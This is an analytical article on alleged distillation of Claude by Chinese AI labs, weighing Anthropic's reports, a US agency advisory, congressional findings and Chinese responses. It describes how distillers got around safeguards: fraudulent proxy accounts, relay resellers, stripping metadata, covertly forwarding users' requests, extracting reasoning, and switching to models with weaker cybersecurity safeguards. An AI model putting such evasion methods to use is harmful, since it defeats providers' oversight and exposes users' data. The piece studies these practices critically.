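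In February, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which Lambert reasonably dismissed as too few to matter much. In July, DeepSeek sent about that many every four hours. Lambert may still be right about the earlier traffic, but July's volume is too large to dismiss for the same reason.

Zhipu's traffic came in a burst. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to it in ten days of June, and over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July. If the ten days fall within the 17, the other seven had only about 400,000 exchanges. A ban could explain the drop, or Zhipu may have finished collecting data.

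### Forwarding customers' requests

Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Opus models. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan and averaged fewer than six requests a day each. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and built a system to turn them into training data.

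Customers are useful to a distiller because they supply realistic, varied tasks for free, and inventing millions of those is hard. They also react to the answers. If a programmer replies that the code still crashes, the distiller learns that the answer was bad.

Moonshot may have forwarded some requests simply to keep customers happy with better answers, or because it was short of chips. Showing a customer an answer without saving it isn't distillation, although it still breaks Anthropic's rules. Anthropic counts all 23 million exchanges as distillation attacks without saying how many Moonshot saved.

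Forwarded requests were probably a small part of that total. At 30,000 a day, they would come to about 2.8 million over the three months, or 12% of it. Anthropic says Moonshot also harvested Claude's reasoning "through other means", but doesn't describe them.

Some people use DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified these tools, tagged the users, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. A programmer who had connected Claude Code to DeepSeek, perhaps to save money, could therefore have received answers from Claude instead.

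Anthropic could see much of this in its own traffic. An app usually puts a fixed instruction before each customer's message, and it would be a strong clue if that instruction told Claude to answer as Kimi. Requests in a chat also normally include the earlier conversation. If that history contains a customer's reply to an answer from Claude, the customer almost certainly saw the answer.

Anthropic can't tell from the traffic what Moonshot or DeepSeek told their customers. It would need the companies' terms and notices, and it says it doesn't know whether Moonshot informed anyone. It could also have tested the forwarding directly by buying access to Kimi, sending a unique phrase and searching Claude's logs for it, but it doesn't mention such a test.

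Outsiders could partly check for forwarding themselves, because Moonshot has released the weights of some Kimi models. A researcher could run one of these models and compare its answers with those from Moonshot's paid service. The CISPA researchers who caught resellers substituting models made a similar comparison. But the check would work only while the forwarding continued, and could easily miss it if only a small share of requests were forwarded.

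Resellers do swap models, so a dishonest one could in principle have sold Claude as Kimi without Moonshot's knowledge. But they normally sell a cheap model as an expensive one. Selling Opus as Kimi would lose money unless the reseller got Claude for free, which is possible with stolen access keys. A reseller would also have little reason to build the training system that Anthropic describes.

On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Semafor). A second provider's accusation makes it less likely that Anthropic simply made a mistake about Moonshot, but it is weaker evidence if OpenAI began its search with indicators that Anthropic had shared.

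### Replaying and cleaning stored material

Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and coding sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Claude turned long conversations into cleaner examples, wrote simulated exchanges between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of some answers. It also reconstructed the programming environments the customers had been working in. A student model can reuse each environment, so 400,000 requests could support a lot of training.

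A provider can probably recognise replayed sessions because a stored conversation can arrive all at once, with another model's answers already in it, while a live one arrives one message at a time, with pauses while the person reads and types. This may be how Anthropic came to think that Xiaomi, unlike Moonshot, hadn't shown Claude's answers to its customers.

Xiaomi also offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model and later extended it. Anthropic wrote that Xiaomi "may have" done this in order to use developers' sessions for distillation. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, which fits that explanation because a company has to collect sessions before it can replay them. The timing doesn't establish Xiaomi's intention, though, because AI companies often use free trials to attract developers, and Xiaomi could have decided afterwards to use the sessions it had.

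Zhipu, which makes the GLM models and uses the name Z.ai outside China, mostly had Claude clean up reasoning that it had already taken from Claude. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's 3 million exchanges over ten days in June were for this cleaning, but it counted only 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning process, about a quarter of the total. That count may cover only one of several cleaning stages. Zhipu also used Claude to filter training data, judge its models' outputs, and write tasks with solutions and tests.

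Anthropic says that before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. It says they used another American lab's best model to solve the challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

Zhipu had first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the other two models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". The safeguards therefore seem to have worked, but much of the distillation moved to a competitor. Anthropic's count would include the grading but not the answers Zhipu collected on that competitor's servers.

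### Buying transcripts

SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, trained models on other people's exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime bought the transcripts from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through apps or routing services that logged their exchanges and sold the logs.

These exchanges were a programmer's real work or a student's real homework, and would look that way in Anthropic's logs. The sale took place later, between other companies, so Anthropic would normally need outside evidence to discover it, such as a vendor's records or a copy of the dataset.

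SenseTime's engineers may have accidentally revealed the purchases to Anthropic. They used Claude to write the distillation pipeline, the programs that prepare the transcripts and train a model on them, and to launch and monitor training runs. Such code usually includes the name of the data it loads. Anthropic doesn't say it learned of the purchases this way, but this seems the simplest explanation. If another lab bought the same transcripts and wrote its code with a different company's model, Anthropic's logs would contain no sign of the purchase.

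Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller, a proxy service operated through a shell company that doesn't disclose its parent. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. From this, Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted to collect users' exchanges with those models for training.

The choice of models is weak evidence for that. People in China can easily buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller that only wanted to make money might also sell only American ones. The ownership is much more suggestive, since a lab that trains coding models has an obvious use for other people's coding sessions. But request traffic could show little more than that MiniMax and the reseller shared servers. To establish ownership, Anthropic would need something like company registers, payment records or a witness, and it hasn't said what evidence it has. It also doesn't report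 finding the harvested exchanges in MiniMax's training data.

### What Anthropic's investigators probably read

In February, Anthropic attributed its cases mainly through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Several of the September findings can't have come from such data. For example, Anthropic reported why Zhipu's staff preferred one model to another, and that a customer's document described a company's flagship AI programme. Investigators or their software almost certainly examined the text of the requests.

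Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic is fairly open about how it investigated. In a case about dating apps that used Claude to impersonate people, it describes what it found in "sampled exchanges" and in the operators' developer documentation. The distillation cases contain the same kind of detail, so the investigators probably worked in much the same way.

Anthropic's analysts can't have read every exchange. At ten seconds each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would take one person about 32 years of full-time work to read. More likely, software searched for recurring features, such as a fixed instruction, and analysts read a sample of the results. If so, Anthropic's description of a pipeline could be very reliable, but the total number of exchanges would depend on how well the software separated that pipeline's traffic from other traffic. The exact figure of 770,609 suggests that Zhipu's cleaning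 requests were unusually easy to recognise.

It is harder to explain how Anthropic knew that DeepSeek tagged its own users, because the tagging happened on DeepSeek's servers before any request reached Anthropic. The tags may have stayed in the forwarded requests, or a DeepSeek engineer may have asked Claude for help with the code that added them. Otherwise, Anthropic must have had a source outside its own traffic, perhaps another lab or someone at DeepSeek.

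The text of requests, especially code from a lab's training pipeline, can be much better evidence than anything OpenAI disclosed about DeepSeek. But Anthropic learns less from it about labs that keep their pipeline work away from Claude, so the seven companies in the report may be the less careful distillers rather than the biggest ones.

Readers also have to rely on Anthropic's paraphrase of the evidence. Its claim about why Zhipu's employees changed models could be based on dozens of frank messages or on one code comment. Anthropic could publish the relevant lines with names removed so that readers can judge for themselves, which would reveal very little about anyone's customers.

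### People who never chose Claude

The forwarded and replayed requests contained names, email addresses, company data and other sensitive material from hundreds of people, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user it thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked what appeared to be Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. In another, an engineer working on a system for a Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working login details from several large firms.

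DeepSeek's customers included an IT operator whose requests contained login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic linked the data to an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Other customers were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, including a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

Each request also passed through a proxy service, which may have kept a copy. The labs bear most of the responsibility, because their customers had no chance to object. Anthropic thinks the labs probably broke privacy laws and their own terms of service, but it doesn't name the laws or quote the terms.

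Anthropic's own position is awkward too, because the customers hadn't agreed to let it read their files, and the person on the Chengdu cameras hadn't agreed to any of this. But Anthropic could hardly have discovered the forwarding without looking at requests, and the customers are better off knowing about it. Anthropic left out names, although an employer who recognises a project might still work out which engineer exposed it.

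Anthropic doesn't say in the report's distillation chapter whether it warned the owners of the exposed login details, how long it keeps such material or whether it gave any to the US government. The last question is especially sensitive because the material includes military and police data, which intelligence agencies would want.

Chinese media quickly covered this part of the report. *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), from Caixin, a leading Chinese business publication, put the alleged leak of Chinese users' data in its headline. Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary whose title calls the founders of China's AI labs politically foolish, argued that Anthropic had used the phrase "distillation attack" for very different charges: breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and the silent forwarding of users' requests. It also argued that Anthropic wanted American lawmakers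 to ban training on another model's outputs instead of leaving the matter as a commercial dispute.

The charges are separate, but that doesn't help the labs much, because sending customers' files to another company without telling the customers would be wrong even if Anthropic had permitted distillation. Huxiu's commentary itself advises Chinese labs to keep real users' data completely apart from any distillation work.

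### Anthropic's defences by late 2026

Anthropic tries to ban all of an organisation's proxy accounts together. This is probably its best defence against forwarding, because a forwarded request may contain nothing suspicious, and Anthropic finds these accounts through metadata.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can also demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. This makes accounts more expensive to replace, but Uren had already described suppliers who recruit people to pass such checks.

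Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. In one lab's trial of over 12,000 requests, most of these attempts had failed but some had succeeded. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that the latest version of the classifier works in two stages and has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If Anthropic measures this rate per request, the classifier could still wrongly block up to a million of every billion legitimate requests.

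Customers should at least be able to tell when Anthropic intervenes against distillation, and to complain if it is wrong. Anthropic's launch text for Fable 5, quoted by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2026), says that users can see these interventions. Some of the model's other safeguards work silently.

Other measures reduce what a distiller gets from a successful request. Besides summarising Claude's reasoning, Anthropic has added "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before that reasoning in a longer conversation. 许 reports that the rule covers accounts created after 31 August 2026, so its effect depends partly on how many older accounts the proxy services still control. Older Claude models also can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet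 5.5's reasoning. Some honest developers had to update their software to comply.

Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has again charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for a lab that pays its own bills, but a proxy service using a stolen access key may leave the bill with the key's owner. Legitimate customers also pay when these safeguards block their requests by mistake.

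According to 许, Anthropic had by then banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans under all its policies in the second half of 2025, so distillation probably accounts for a small share of the company's account bans.

Anthropic also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. This means a provider can make money by making less effort to detect distillation. Anthropic presumably earned something from many of the exchanges in its September counts, except where the operators paid with stolen cards or used stolen keys.

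Anthropic's headline result for October was a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest, but the statement quoted by Reuters covers only "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". A lab that forwards its customers' requests can still save Claude's ordinary answers, and a data vendor can still sell old transcripts, without necessarily affecting that number.

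Other providers use a similar mix of measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

### How much a student gains

Anthropic says it has found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the labs harvested. The September report gives no figures for how many exchanges this takes, and the campaigns range from Xiaomi's 400,000 to Alibaba's 151 million. If a significant gain takes 100,000 exchanges, all the campaigns with a count were big enough to matter, but if it takes 20 million, only Alibaba's and Moonshot's were.

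Anthropic released some results in October. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The lower score supports Anthropic's decision to summarise.

It doesn't show how much distillation adds to the student's score, because the reported results don't include the score before training. If the student started at 70%, training on the summaries added less than 2 points and training on the full reasoning added more than 10. If it started at 50%, the summaries added about 22 points and the full reasoning about 30, so a distiller limited to summaries would still get most of the benefit. The results also don't include the number of exchanges, so they can't be used to test Anthropic's claim about small volumes.

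A public example partly supports that claim. DeepSeek openly trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, according to the software company MindStudio. Moonshot's count of exchanges is almost 29 times that number, and Xiaomi's is about half of it. But DeepSeek had selected those samples for training, while an exchange in Anthropic's counts may be a single grade or one step in a programming task. If one comparable sample took 30 exchanges, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would yield only about 400,000 samples.

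Lambert is more sceptical in *How distillation is used today*. He notes that Open Thoughts and Olmo, two projects that build reasoning models in the open, found it very hard to improve their methods by switching to the strongest teacher models. The best teacher was often a smaller, unexpected model. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important, which fits his earlier point about reinforcement learning.

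Lambert's examples are a good reason not to assume that Claude's answers make excellent training data just because Claude is an excellent model. But open projects don't normally have the full reasoning of closed models, so their experience may understate what a lab could do with it. Anthropic's 8.6-point difference suggests that the full reasoning matters a lot. That comparison doesn't measure how useful Claude is for grading or cleaning data, which is what Zhipu mostly used it for.

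Anthropic's claim that distillation can also pass on dangerous abilities has some outside support. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), open models gained such abilities from a frontier model's harmless-looking answers in a scientific field.

Anthropic could back up its claim about small volumes with a graph of a student model's scores before training and after training on 10,000, 100,000 and a million exchanges. Because it ran the experiments itself, it could publish the graph without exposing any customers or explaining how it catches distillers.

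## What governments, other investigators and the accused companies say

Most of what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have disclosed comes from servers that outsiders can't inspect, but observers with separate information could confirm or correct their accounts. The US government accused Chinese labs of distillation in April, July and September 2026, a House committee looked into the resellers, and Reuters journalists read hundreds of Chinese documents. The accused companies have said little in public, and the Chinese government has mostly responded on their behalf.

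### Six companies and a long list of models

On 8 September the NSA, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The six include StepFun, a Shanghai lab that does not appear in Anthropic's reports. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

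| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models, three Gemini models | Improving M2 |
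| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models, five versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". That is vague, and low compared with Anthropic's count of over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone.

Their boldest claim is that distillation forms the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a lab could distil on a huge scale and still make most of its progress through its own research.

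The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research and experiments. "Misleading" better describes the way many commentators used the figure. SecureWorld noted that the agencies gave no cost estimate of their own.

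### Teachers that came out after their students

Some of the dates in the DeepSeek entry can't be right. DeepSeek had released the first versions of V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, by January 2025. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so neither could have helped to train those first versions.

Later versions explain much of this. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for its updates, revising R1 in May 2025 and releasing V3.1 that August and V3.2 in December. Answers from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into V3.2, but DeepSeek would then have been collecting them into the autumn, and the agencies say it collected answers "between late 2024 and mid-2025". The agencies must have got either the period or the list of models wrong, perhaps by merging findings from several campaigns into one entry.

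The mistake could easily lead readers to take the entry as confirmation that DeepSeek built the original R1 on outputs from American models. But most of the twelve models listed went on sale after R1 came out. The clear exceptions are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. The list leaves out o1, the obvious teacher model for R1.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after the first M2 came out, so Gemini 3 Pro could only have helped with an update to M2. In Moonshot's entry, the agencies list both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. These problems don't show that the accusations are false, but Google would probably have noticed the duplicate if asked to check the list.

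### Do the agencies have evidence of their own?

Part of the advisory repeats what the companies had already published. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe MiniMax moving its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February. They also cite "industry disclosures" of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the skills Moonshot wanted, and they closely match Anthropic's February list.

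The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product. SecureWorld reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one, remove identifying metadata and choose the cheapest way to reach a model. A provider sees only the requests to its own service, so it would struggle to observe how a lab chooses between providers.

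That kind of knowledge could come from intercepted communications, which are the NSA's speciality, or from someone inside a lab. But it could also come from Anthropic. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to develop its internal software, which may have included the routing system.

One entry in Moonshot's list, GPT-oss-20b, is harder to trace to a provider because anyone can download this open model from OpenAI and run it on their own computers. If Moonshot did that, OpenAI would have seen no requests. Whoever added the model to the list may have seen Moonshot's own files, a reseller's menu or possibly a research paper. Distilling an openly released model is a poor example of "malicious" distillation.

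In their entry on Alibaba, the agencies say the company was already distilling Claude in late 2025. If so, that would explain how Claude's answers could have reached Qwen3.5, which came out before the campaign that Anthropic reported to senators. The agencies may have discovered this themselves, or Anthropic may have told them privately, since it was sharing findings with the government by February.

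My best reading of these clues is that the agencies had some information of their own and mixed it with the companies' findings. They don't identify the source of each claim, so the advisory only weakly corroborates any particular one. Labelling each finding as the government's own, a company's or from public sources would help a great deal and needn't expose an informant.

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, because Chinese officials could have learned about the campaigns from Anthropic's blog.

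### Warning signs and altered answers

The agencies tell providers to watch how much each account uses compared with what its subscription costs. Someone on a flat monthly plan rarely uses the whole allowance, so a group of accounts that all do so every day stands out. New accounts that go straight to maximum use are another warning sign, because people usually try a product out first, while a lab replacing a banned account already has requests waiting. The agencies also tell providers to look for traffic on the scale of a large business.

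These signs would make some campaigns much easier to detect than others. Alibaba's accounts would have stood out on their busiest day, but most of the accounts in Anthropic's February cases were not active enough to stand out. A programmer who buys a subscription and leaves several AI agents running overnight could also show all of these signs on the first day.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld lists the options as shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, and a changed style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew would find another way, but it should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change.

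To follow this advice, a provider has to know which accounts belong to researchers. It can easily identify an institute that has a contract, but it will have difficulty identifying a doctoral student who pays by credit card. SecureWorld added that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their answers have got worse without notice. Anthropic's interventions in Fable 5 avoid that problem because users can see them.

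### The White House memo and Kimi K3

Earlier government statements contained less evidence. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo on "adversarial distillation". According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that the government had information about campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China. Asia Times quotes his claim that these entities used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions).

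Anthropic had reported a similar number two months earlier. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* said the company was probably at least partly responsible for alerting the White House, but this was a guess based on Anthropic's talks with officials that month.

Kratsios promised that the government would tell American companies about attempts to distil their models, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington policy institute IAPS, said the plan needed specific accountability mechanisms and should address access to advanced chips. Lawfare doubted that the plan would leave China's labs "shaking in their boots". The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a tougher bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise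 sanctions against them.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3, which it had released on 16 July, from Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. In September the agencies repeated the accusation, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but did not say how much.

Fable 5 was on sale by 12 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and it can't have trained a model that size from scratch in five weeks, but it could have fine-tuned K3 on Fable's answers.

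OpenAI was more cautious at the time. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. Kratsios's accusation concerned Claude, so the two statements are compatible, but Brockman was undecided even with access to OpenAI's logs. OpenAI accused Moonshot about ten weeks later.

### Sharing warnings between companies

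Both the memo and the advisory call for more information sharing. A lab that spreads its requests over four providers may look unremarkable to each of them, but if they compared records, matching payment cards or network addresses could show that one customer sent all the requests. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes wider sharing between American developers as one of the memo's main measures.

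The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to do this, since it already brings the main American labs together. But the agencies also want cloud platforms and API aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, to take part. An aggregator may see a lab's requests to several providers at once, though it also earns money from those requests.

SecureWorld noted that the agencies didn't say who would run such a system or what legal protection participants would have. Anthropic had asked for clearer antitrust rules for the same reason. In July 2025 the US government proposed a centre for sharing AI security information, but in February 2026 a CISA official said it had no timeline.

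Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly marks a university's accounts as a front for a Chinese lab, the university could lose access to other providers' models too.

### The relay business

The House Select Committee on China, which took OpenAI's evidence in 2025, examined how Chinese users reach American models. On 16 April 2026 it announced a new investigation, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, in the press release *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. Most of the report concerns chips and the machines that make them. The section on distillation largely repeats the providers' disclosures, but the committee's staff also looked at resellers' websites and software.

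Much of the trade runs on free "relay" programs, which receive requests in one format and pass them on to many models. The House Select Committee on China highlights two, One API and New API, which people have copied and modified roughly 11,000 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. The number of copies shows how easily someone can set up a relay, but it doesn't measure distillation, because an ordinary company can use the same software to manage its own access to several models.

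On its website, a reseller called CloseAI advertises "model distillation training" as a main use of its service and seeks customers whom American providers have repeatedly banned. Its pricing page lists a "ban cost" beside currency exchange and payment fees, so CloseAI expects to lose accounts and passes the expense on to its customers. This is good evidence that bans raise the price of access, because CloseAI has no reason to help Anthropic or OpenAI make their case.

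The committee says CloseAI's customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Tsinghua University and Peking University. The source is CloseAI's homepage, and a reseller might well exaggerate its client list. Even a genuine client could be a single department that wanted help with programming.

Another service, Chatfire, is a wholesaler that supplies access to more than 70 smaller relay operators. Its website claims that it processes over $1 million of API usage a day, or about $365 million a year, but a claim that large needs stronger evidence. If it is roughly right, banning one small reseller would achieve little, because the wholesaler could supply another.

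BianXie AI claims more than 20,000 customers and says Chinese doctoral students in the United States back it. Records on an affiliated blog show OpenAI accounts registered through networks at Yale and Columbia. The committee thinks students may help run or supply the service. Students could also be selling spare accounts, or someone could be misusing the universities' networks.

The committee says it has not confirmed whether the American providers knew about these services or had traced abuse to them. It also does not connect any of the services to a campaign that Anthropic or OpenAI has reported. The research shows a large market that distillers could use and at least one seller seeking them as customers.

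Its argument about the Chinese state is weaker. The committee found that the relay services' traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom, and concluded that companies answerable to the state can access every prompt and answer. But those two firms carry a huge share of China's internet traffic. Requests to a model are also normally encrypted, so a telecom company can see that a customer is contacting a relay but can't read the prompts. The relay operator can read them, and Chinese law could require it to hand them over.

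The committee wants Congress to treat adversarial distillation as industrial espionage. Its proposed definition would cover anyone who breaches a model's terms of service by using its outputs to improve a competing system, even without fake accounts or disguised locations. It could therefore apply to an American start-up as well as to DeepSeek. The committee concedes that it uses the word "steal" broadly and that existing law doesn't clearly reach all of the conduct.

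### Evidence from Chinese documents

Some of the best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November. Singapore's AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the results.

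These papers give details missing from the providers' evidence, including the teacher model, the student model and, in the Shanghai case, the number of examples. They show that Alibaba's staff were training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs a year before Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude.

However, the papers don't show fraud or anything close to the scale of Anthropic's counts. The Shanghai project used a few thousand answers and published its method, which is very different from hiding millions of requests behind false identities. A model trained for a paper may also never become a product.

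Reuters also found companies building software to automate distillation and specialists preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer from an American model once and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

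The Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. This supports the view that Beijing knows about the technique and approves of it, but doesn't show that Beijing has directed a campaign against Claude.

An earlier Reuters review, reported by MyJoyOnline, covered papers by researchers linked to the Chinese military and drew partly on material compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. It also found widespread distillation, mostly to build small, specialised models that can run without enormous computing power. American officials often warn that distilled abilities could reach the Chinese military, and these papers suggest that military researchers are doing some of the distilling themselves.

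### Denials and silence

Moonshot has denied the accusation about K3. According to AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*, the company attributed the model to its own advances. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Freifeld asked about Anthropic's letter in June. Neither Alibaba nor Shanghai Jiao Tong University answered Reuters' questions about the papers in November. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons not to comment.

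The Chinese government has been much more vocal. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander". In May, the state-run Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) attacked an American diplomatic campaign about distillation. China also rejected the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

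China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), which responded to threats of sanctions over K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had no legal backing. It did not deny that Moonshot had sent requests to Claude.

The complaint about evidence was fair in Kratsios's case, because he had offered none. Anthropic had published traffic counts and some of its reasons for blaming particular labs, but not the logs, so the complaint is less fair when applied to it.

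The ministry also has a point about the law. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. It says a charge of unauthorised computer access might fit better because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. So American prosecutors may have a stronger case over the fake accounts than over the distillation.

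The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is true of the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, but not of fine-tuning. The ministry added that some Chinese models already lead the world. A model that outperforms every model it could have learned from must have learned something elsewhere, but it may still have started from another model's answers.

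Finally, the ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models, but without naming any. Some Chinese developers allow this, including DeepSeek, which released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also saw irony in the American complaints, given Anthropic's own use of other people's data.

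Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Only the American account of the talks is public.

Both governments also have money at stake. The Next Web pointed out that Chinese open models have undercut American ones on price for two years, and that blaming those low prices on theft helps American companies compete.

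### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The American official in the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave measurements. The official was defending a policy, and the other two may have wanted to defend friends or employers.

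Several outside observers take positions between these views. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress. Toner and Lambert doubt that it is the main reason.

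Even Kratsios's memo made more modest claims than the September advisory. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals but let foreign companies sell something similar for less. A lab could save a lot of money this way without getting closer to the best American models.

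People disagree about how much distillation matters partly because they are measuring different things. Just Security puts the average lag between Chinese and American models at about seven months since 2023. If distillation saved a Chinese lab four months, for example, the lag without it would be eleven months. An official worried about the gap could reasonably call distillation decisive, while an engineer at the lab could reasonably say that most of the work was on other things. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much time distillation saves.

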